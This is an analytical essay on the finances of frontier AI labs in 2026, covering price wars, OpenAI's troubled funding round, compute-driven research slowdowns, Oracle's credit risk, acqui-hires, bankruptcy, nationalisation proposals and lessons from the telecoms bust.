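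Business software companies often keep 20% to 30% of their revenue as operating profit, partly because switching software is slow and expensive for customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted margin, which excludes share-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter of 2026. Both figures are below that range, even though customers were still paying extra for better models.

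Dubach's main comparison is with American steel. In the 1960s, small mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces began making rebar, the cheapest kind of steel. The steelmaker Nucor built its first such mill for $6 million, when a traditional plant cost $500 million or more. The big steelmakers gave up rebar and concentrated on better products, which raised their average profits at first. The small mills then moved up to structural steel and later sheet metal, and Nucor became the largest American steelmaker.

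Airlines are a gloomier comparison. They have high fixed costs, and carrying one more passenger costs them little. According to Dubach, the world's airlines made $36 billion in net profit between 1945 and 2000, or 0.8% of revenue.

A company can stay profitable as prices fall. Dubach notes that Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006 and still reached a record operating margin of 39.5% in early 2025. Apple makes most of the world's smartphone profits with about a fifth of the sales. In both cases customers find it expensive to leave, and Dubach doubts that a company selling access to a model can achieve the same.

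### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how easily customers can switch labs, how well distillation works, and how much of their spending labs have already committed to by contract.

Switching is easy for software developers. Most providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and Dubach says that changing models takes two lines of code. By its own figures, the AI company Perplexity's largest business accounts use an average of 30 different models, though its service makes switching unusually simple. Customers who have paid to adapt a model to their own data find it harder to leave.

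Large companies probably move more slowly than Dubach suggests, because they must approve a new supplier and test whether their agents still work. Consumers have habits and saved conversations that make switching harder. OpenAI gets about half of its revenue from consumers, so it might keep its prices up better in a stall than Anthropic, though Anthropic's losses are much smaller today. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay per token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Those customers can move part of their work to a cheaper model without cancelling anything.

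Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This lets the developer skip much of the expensive work of finding out how to produce good answers.

While the best models keep improving, a distilled model always copies a slightly outdated one. In a stall, the model being copied would stay the same, so each attempt could get closer to matching it. Leading labs can forbid distillation in their terms of use, but their customers still see the answers that can be used for it.

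Distillation also helps the leading labs, because a lab can train a small model on its own large one and serve most customers with the small one. The lab might then keep its margin for a while even as prices fell. It is unclear whether distilled copies will remain unreliable on very long tasks, where small differences in failure rates add up. If they do, the best labs could still charge more for that work.

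Fixed contracts matter most to the optimists' case, which depends on cutting research. Anthropic's agreed payments for the next twelve months are nearly 80% higher than its recent rate of compute spending, so in a stall its computing bill would rise before it could fall. OpenAI has not published its contracts, so outsiders don't know how much it could cut.

Chip contracts can also push prices down. A lab that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of running them. It would lower its prices to put idle chips to use, much as an airline does to fill its last seats, and its rivals would have to follow.

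The optimists are probably right about the industry as a whole, because customers value existing models and some company would keep selling them. But the pessimists have the better argument about individual labs, especially those with long contracts and customers who pay by the token. Alder would need almost everything to go well to break even.

### What OpenAI's price cuts suggest

Prices have already fallen sharply while models were improving. The table lists OpenAI's price cuts for developers in the summer of 2026. Luna, Terra and Sol are its small, medium and large models, and OpenAI added the more powerful Astra in September.

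| Date | Model | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% lower |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% lower |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol | more than 20% lower |
| September | GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol | half or less of the previous version's price |

*OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) reports the July cuts, and *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (Business Standard, 2026) reports the August cut. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the September prices. Per million tokens, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 for input, the same as Alibaba charged for Qwen 3.5 in February, and $0.50 for output. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output.

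OpenAI says it could afford the July price cuts because its models had become cheaper to run. Moyo reports that GPT-5.6 had helped make the company's systems more efficient. The News International's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses seek lower AI costs* (2026) instead connects the cuts to cheaper Chinese rivals and customers' worries about rising bills. Both explanations are probably true. Lower costs made the cuts possible, but a company losing more than $12 billion a quarter would be unlikely to pass on all the savings without some pressure from competitors.

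OpenAI's deepest price cut in July was on its cheapest model, where open-weight rivals are strongest. That fits Dubach's steel comparison, except that OpenAI chose to compete for the cheap end of the market instead of giving it up.

OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the quarter when most of its price cuts took effect, so customers must have used its models much more. If the average price had fallen by 30%, for example, use would have had to grow almost threefold. Alder would need about the same growth after a 40% price cut. But OpenAI was also releasing better models at the time, and in a stall, lower prices alone would have to attract all the extra use.

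### Anthropic's slow third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz mentions two possible reasons for the slowdown besides customers' dislike of several new Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable, Anthropic's stronger model, had data retention problems, which the company discusses in its prospectus, and some people say businesses use less AI in the summer.

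The percentage growth rates make the slowdown look worse than it was. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, about a fifth less. To grow by 144% again, it would have had to add almost $17 billion in the third quarter, more than its entire second-quarter revenue.

Lower prices explain only a little of the change. Without the $600 million that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic, its growth would have been about 52%.

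The two labs' combined revenue is better evidence about a general stall. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27.0 billion in the third. The increase grew from $7.8 billion to $8.7 billion even as Anthropic's growth slowed. Anthropic had lost ground to a rival, as OpenAI had a few months earlier.

Anthropic kept growing afterwards. The research firm Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. At October's rate, its fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, 18% more than in the third. That would be its slowest growth of the year, though Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again. Investors still paid more than the planned price for its shares in November.

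## How investors withdraw and what happens to a lab that runs short

Investors usually withdraw by buying fewer shares, paying less for them, attaching conditions or charging more interest, rather than refusing a lab outright. Each change leaves the lab less time to find money elsewhere. This can happen while models are still improving quickly, as it did to OpenAI in autumn 2026.

### Smaller rounds, lower prices and conditions

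A lab that raises a smaller funding round has to ask for money again sooner, and the next investors will want to know why the last ones held back.

A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the previous one. Suppose Larch, the invented lab, has 100 million shares and needs to raise $100 million. At $10 a share, the price investors last paid, it has to sell 10 million new shares, about 9% of the enlarged company. If the price falls to $4, it has to sell 25 million, or 20%. The lower price also makes staff options to buy shares at $10 almost worthless, so rivals can hire those people more cheaply.

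Early investors often have a contract that protects them against down rounds. Their shares convert into ordinary shares at a set price, and a common clause lowers that price after a down round:

*new conversion price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)*

*A* is the number of shares before the round, *B* is the number the new investors would have received for their money at the old price, and *C* is the number the lab sold. Larch's new conversion price is $10 × 110 ÷ 125, or $8.80. An investor with 20 million protected shares can now convert them into 22.7 million, which reduces the percentage of the company that founders and staff own. A stricter clause would lower the conversion price to $4 and give that investor 50 million shares.

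Labs therefore try hard to avoid down rounds. They may raise less money to keep their valuation up, or accept money that arrives only after a milestone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described $35 billion from Amazon as conditional on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon paid without waiting for either because it also wanted OpenAI's cloud business. An investor with nothing to sell OpenAI would probably have waited, and a lab would struggle to meet either condition if AI progress stalled.

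Borrowing also gets harder. Chinese financial media reported in July that lenders had cut a loan to SoftBank, backed by its OpenAI shares, from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found it too hard to value a private company. A listing would have given them a market price, so delaying one can make it harder for a lab's shareholders, as well as the lab, to borrow.

### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

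OpenAI began the round in September and had still not filled it in early December.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI seeks $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion |
| 23 October | The press reports a cut in the valuation to $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | Investors' deadline to commit; some reduce their amounts |
| 31 October | The press reports a cut in the target to $20 billion |
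| 2 November | Investors have committed about $11 billion |
| 2 December | OpenAI has given investors more time |

OpenAI lowered its valuation as AI shares were falling, according to *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026). Two days later, it still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue. People close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to a share listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). A bridge round is meant to fund a company until a larger sale of shares.

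That description is partly believable, because OpenAI probably still has most of the $122 billion it raised in March. But a company that is only being opportunistic can abandon a round when the price drops, and OpenAI kept this one open after *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported the smaller target. OpenAI also planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

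The $11 billion would cover about three months of OpenAI's cash burn at its 2026 rate. This is still not a down round, because the $1.25 trillion valuation is well above the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money in March. Buyers would receive at most 1.6% of the company for $20 billion.

OpenAI's delay in listing probably created the need for a bridge. This round's poor results did not cause the delay. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already told staff in August that Anthropic might list first, adding, "we are running our own race".

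### Price, rivals, cash burn or fear of a stall

The investors are reluctant largely because of the labs' valuations. Landymore reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, almost $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. The table compares valuations with annualized revenue, in billions of dollars.

| | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
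|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first price, with August's revenue figure | 1,400 | about 70 | 20 |
| OpenAI's first price, with September's figure | 1,400 | 50 | 28 |
| OpenAI's reduced price | 1,250 | 50 | 25 |
| Anthropic's share sale | 1,500 | 68 | 22 |

OpenAI cut its price by 11% after cutting its revenue figure by almost 30%, so even after the discount investors were paying more for each dollar of revenue than they would have paid on the August figure. To return to a price of 20 times revenue, OpenAI would have had to accept a valuation of about $1 trillion.

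Anthropic also made OpenAI harder to sell to investors. It published its accounts in late October, as OpenAI's deadline approached and OpenAI's investors were complaining that they could not see the company's finances clearly. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." Investors also worried about how fast OpenAI was using cash.

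Things got worse when AI-linked shares fell sharply on the day of the deadline, as investors questioned whether data centres would earn enough to justify their cost.

None of the investors in these reports said they feared that models would stop improving. METR's measurements showed rapid progress that autumn, and Anthropic's share sale raised a record sum, although at a valuation well below the $2 trillion that investors had first expected. OpenAI's disappointing GPT-6.2 probably hurt the round, but one lab falling behind is different from a general stall. Fear of a stall therefore explains little of the shortfall. It may still have played some part, because anyone who doubts that data centres will pay for themselves is partly doubting that future models will be worth much more than today's.

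### How a shortage of money slows progress

A funding shortage can slow a lab's progress even if investors were not yet worried about a slowdown. A lab with less money buys less compute, so its next model improves less. Customers then have less reason to switch to it or pay more, revenue falls short of expectations, and investors offer even less.

The link between compute and progress is the easiest part of this loop to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. The length of the tasks AI could complete grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months, and so did the compute that went into research. Their model has three main assumptions:

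- The length of the tasks a model can do depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms.
- Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time.
- Compute limits progress and researchers' time does not, so AI systems can't speed up research simply by doing more of the thinking.

From these it follows that the two growth rates are proportional:

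*future growth in task length = future growth in compute × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in compute)*

If compute takes twice as long to double, task length also takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the prediction that task length rises with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales when training methods are similar. They used two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how much data each model was trained on. They do not treat the test as decisive, because the line flattened a little at the top and the test covered only two families.

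They then used OpenAI's spending forecast from September 2025, in which compute kept growing at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In this projection, AI reached 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as the flattening suggests, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

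The dates in that forecast are already outdated. Models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and at METR's latest growth rate they would reach month-long tasks (about 167 working hours) around autumn 2027. If compute growth halved and the proportional rule held, they would reach them nine months later, around mid-2028.

The faster progress also casts doubt on the third assumption. AI agents now do a good deal of the labs' research, and they may have sped it up by more than extra compute alone would have. Accounting for human researchers makes little difference, because halving compute growth would still slow progress by about 45%. Accounting for AI researchers could matter more, but a lab has to run those agents on its own chips, so a compute shortage would leave it with fewer of them.

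A small funding gap can have a large effect on research. For example, a lab with OpenAI's 2027 budget and no savings would plan to spend $145 billion, with $105 billion coming from customers and $40 billion from investors. If compute takes the same share of spending as in OpenAI's five-year plan, it would cost about $110 billion. If half of that is for research and investors provide only $20 billion, the shortfall would equal 14% of the lab's planned spending but about 36% of its research compute budget.

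The lab can't turn customers away, so it cuts the whole $20 billion from research compute, which drops from $55 billion to $35 billion. On the same assumption, OpenAI's research compute in 2026 was about $25 billion, so research spending would grow by 40% instead of 120%. By the proportional rule, a cut of only a seventh in the lab's total budget would slow its models' improvement to roughly half the planned speed.

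OpenAI forecasts that its March funding will last until 2028, which gives it some protection. Long compute contracts also help, because a lab that can't cancel them may as well keep using the chips for research until it runs out of cash.

The loop is much weaker for the industry than for one lab. When a lab gives up its chips, another lab usually rents them and the research continues there. Research would slow across the industry only if the cloud companies built less, and they are short of cash too. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for all six large cloud companies it covers, with no recovery until 2029. They will still need lenders in 2028, when OpenAI's March funding is due to run out.

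### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

Oracle, a business software company that now builds data centres for AI, would probably suffer most if OpenAI stopped paying its bills. In July 2026, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above speculative grade, or "junk" (Ranganathan, *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Reuters). Moody's and Fitch rated Oracle one step higher, but Moody's had warned that it might lower its rating.

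S&P had expected Oracle to spend $60 billion on data centres and other equipment in the year to May 2027, but Oracle said it would spend $90 billion to $95 billion. According to the trade publication PPC Land, S&P now expects the company to burn nearly $42 billion that year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion.

OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle roughly $320 billion, about half of the $638 billion that Oracle's customers have committed. Spread over five years, that would be $64 billion a year, close to Oracle's revenue in its last financial year. The total is also more than a third of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute and infrastructure by 2030, although some of the payments may come after that.

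Oracle rents many of its buildings for 15 to 19 years but sells computing on contracts of up to five. S&P's analyst Andrew Chang called this mismatch an "absolutely key risk". It could hurt Oracle as follows:

1. OpenAI can't raise enough money and pays late, pays less or stops paying.
2. Oracle still owes rent on the buildings, with $260 billion of leases due to start by 2029.
3. It looks for new tenants while other labs are also cutting back, and has to accept lower prices.
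4. Its earnings fall and S&P lowers its rating to junk.
5. Funds that may hold only investment-grade bonds have to sell Oracle's, and its interest costs rise.

Oracle is very close to the fourth step. S&P expects its debt to peak at 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and could cut the rating again if the ratio stayed above 4.5. Earnings just over 2% below forecast would push the peak above 4.5. Some financing already depends on the rating, including $14 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Michigan and the interest on a $10 billion credit line.

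Bond investors were more worried about Oracle than the rating agencies were. In August, Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%, compared with 2.5% to 3.5% for Alphabet's and Amazon's. Insuring $100 of Oracle's bonds against default for a year cost $2.15, compared with about $0.80 for its peers' bonds. If bondholders expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar, Oracle's price implies a default risk of up to 3.6% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because the price also includes a profit for the sellers of the insurance.

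Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor, thinks even a BBB− rating is too generous for Oracle. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, quotes a call on which S&P conceded that Oracle's current figures are not investment grade. S&P was giving the company time because it expects the contracts to produce cash in their third to fifth years. Koharki also objects that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs to rise only 271%, which implies that Oracle's interest rate will fall even though the company is riskier.

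His first objection is strong because S&P's rating depends on a forecast that OpenAI will pay in full. His second is weaker because companies usually count interest on unfinished buildings as part of the construction cost, so a company that is building heavily can report surprisingly little interest. In S&P's defence, Oracle planned to sell $20 billion of shares in 2026, and some customers now pay in advance.

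Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also lose money if OpenAI or Anthropic failed, but they could use much of the spare computing capacity themselves, while Oracle relies mainly on outside customers. The three companies have far more cash and less debt than Oracle.

### Cutting costs or finding a buyer

A lab short of cash will usually cut costs first. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion, excluding share-based pay. If half of its compute went to research, ending all research would have saved about $6.3 billion. Cutting salaries, marketing and other costs by a third would have saved another $2.8 billion. OpenAI would still have lost about $1.8 billion, and it would have had no new models to sell the following year. To break even, it would also have needed higher revenue or cheaper computing, which would require its suppliers to agree to new terms.

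Suppliers have good reasons to agree to easier terms. Oracle would probably rather accept lower rent, later payment or OpenAI shares than try to replace a customer that accounts for half its order book. A large debtor therefore has some power over its creditors, but a small lab that ran short of money would probably lose its chips.

The lab could instead sell itself to a larger company, roughly as xAI did with SpaceX. Very few companies could buy OpenAI, even at half its current valuation, and competition regulators would examine any such purchase closely. Microsoft would be an obvious candidate because it already owns a large stake and receives much of what OpenAI spends on computing. But any buyer of the whole company would also take on its contracts, so the buyer would have a reason to look for a cheaper way to get what it wants.

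### Hiring the staff and leaving the company behind

The cheaper way is to hire a lab's best people and license its technology, as companies did in two 2024 deals.

Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a chatbot. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its about 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a small profit. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses.

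In August 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, which let Character.AI buy out its outside investors. Most of the staff stayed, and the service kept running without its leading researchers.

A deal like this suits investors when the lab has few debts. It would be much harder at a lab that owes tens of billions of dollars for computing, because the suppliers would be left with claims against a company that had lost its staff. If the lab was already insolvent and the buyer paid too little for its assets, a bankruptcy court could also undo the deal.

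### Bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, about two years after its deal with Google. Futurism, in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), reported that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the $1 billion at which investors once valued the company. A court still has to approve the bid.

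Character.AI's most valuable remaining asset was probably its users. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that the states objected to selling people's private conversations. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will continue and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

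Character.AI is a poor model for a frontier lab's failure because it was a consumer app with serious legal problems and its outside investors had already been paid. But it shows how little a buyer may pay for an AI company after its researchers leave. A frontier lab rents most of its chips, its staff can leave, and its models are out of date within months. OpenAI would still be worth far more than Character.AI at auction because it has 1.2 billion weekly users.

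A lab that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US could keep operating while it reorganizes, and it could reject compute contracts it no longer wants. The supplier would then have a claim for damages, which usually ranks behind the claims of secured lenders.

Suppose Larch fails and a buyer pays $90 million for everything it owns. A lender with a claim on Larch's chips receives the full $40 million it is owed. A cloud company claims $160 million for a rejected contract, and other suppliers claim $40 million. They share the remaining $50 million, so each gets 25 cents on the dollar and shareholders get nothing.

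Landlords may receive even less. The law limits a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. The owner of a data centre with 20 years left on its lease could therefore claim only three years' rent. Courts might not treat a contract for computing as a lease of a building, so the limit would probably apply to only some of a lab's suppliers.

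### The proposal to nationalise failed labs

A government could also take over a lab that the markets had abandoned. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed this in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that frontier models cost a lot, lose their value within months and behave much alike, while competitors give away models only a few months behind. A company selling such a product may never earn a good return, even if hundreds of millions of people find it useful.

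The proposal would split each lab in two. Public research centres, similar to the US national laboratories, would develop the models. Regional utilities would run the computing, under rules like those for water and electricity. The government would not compensate executives and investors generously, and researchers would receive civil service pay.

Schneier and Sanders expect public labs to be more open about their models, carry no advertising and train only on properly licensed data. Competing labs would no longer repeat each other's training runs, which would save money and energy. Congress already oversees about $200 billion a year in research spending. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

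Readers of Schneier's blog raised several objections:

- The labs are not like banks, whose failure can stop the rest of the economy from working, so the government could let them fail.
- Someone would buy the useful parts without public money.
- The government is already running a deficit of $1.9 trillion.
- A government that controlled the leading models could use them for political ends.

One reader replied that distrust of public companies is mainly American, and that other countries run them well. Another pointed out that a researcher with valuable skills deserves to be paid for them.

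Pay is probably the most serious practical difficulty with public ownership. The ordinary civil service pay scale stops near $200,000, well below OpenAI's average base salary, which excludes share awards. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want more can leave. But if private labs survived, many of the best researchers would join them, and the public would own a lab that was falling behind.

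Buying OpenAI would also be expensive to sustain. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's operating loss equals more than a quarter of the research spending that Congress oversees. A public lab could spend less by training fewer models. But if free models are almost as good, as Schneier and Sanders say, the public could use those without buying OpenAI. Their case is stronger if a failed lab has something the free models lack, such as the ability to run safely at a huge scale, or if a foreign government might buy the lab.

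Anthropic's share sale has weakened the proposal's premise since August. Investors may still reject OpenAI, but they plainly have not rejected Anthropic.

A government can also rescue a business without owning it for decades. In 2009 the United States put about $50 billion into General Motors and took it through bankruptcy. The old shareholders lost their money, the factories kept working, and the government later sold its shares at a loss of around $11 billion. A similar rescue would protect a lab's users and perhaps its suppliers.

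### The telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. When investors stopped lending in 2000 and 2001, only a few per cent of the new fibre was in use. Prices for carrying data collapsed, and dozens of companies failed. The table shows what happened to four of the networks.

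| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Winstar (wireless broadband) | Bankrupt in April 2001 | IDT paid about $42.5 million for most of it |
| Global Crossing (undersea and land cables) | Bankrupt in January 2002, with $22.4 billion of listed assets | Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% in 2003 |
| WorldCom (long-distance and internet) | Bankrupt in July 2002, with $107 billion of listed assets, after an $11 billion accounting fraud | Verizon bought the successor, MCI, for about $8.5 billion in 2006 |
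| Tyco's undersea cables | Cost over $2 billion to build | An Indian company in the Tata group paid $130 million in 2005 |

Suppliers had helped pay for the telecom boom. The equipment maker Lucent had offered its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. Winstar used Lucent's loans to buy Lucent's equipment, and it went bankrupt soon after Lucent refused to lend it another $90 million. Lucent lost a customer and the roughly $700 million that Winstar owed it. Chip makers and cloud companies that invest in the labs could face the same choice between putting in more money and writing off what they have already invested.

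Some of the builders survived, including Level 3. Its shares lost more than 95% of their value, but it had enough cash to keep going when others did not, and in July 2002 Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and two other investors put in $500 million. Level 3 then bought failed rivals' networks cheaply, and in 2011 it bought Global Crossing. Its survival is a good argument for a lab to raise cash early, even at a disappointing price.

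Internet traffic kept growing throughout the bust, and cheap capacity later helped companies such as YouTube send video to millions of people. People used the networks as investors had expected, but investors had misjudged who would make money from them.

AI differs from fibre in two important ways. Fibre works for decades, so its new owners could wait years for traffic to catch up, but chips lose most of their value in about six years or less, and an owner who waits that long has little left to sell. The buildings and power connections are more like fibre because they last much longer. The second difference, which helps the labs, is that computing was still scarce in late 2026, whereas most of the fibre was idle in 2001.

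The buyers after 2002 were mostly phone companies with steady profits, patient investors and firms backed by foreign governments, such as Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which belonged to Singapore's state investment company. Today's closest equivalent to the phone companies would be the large cloud companies, which S&P Global Ratings does not expect to have spare cash until 2029. If a lab failed before then, Gulf state investors, who are already leading OpenAI's round, might be among the few able to bid.
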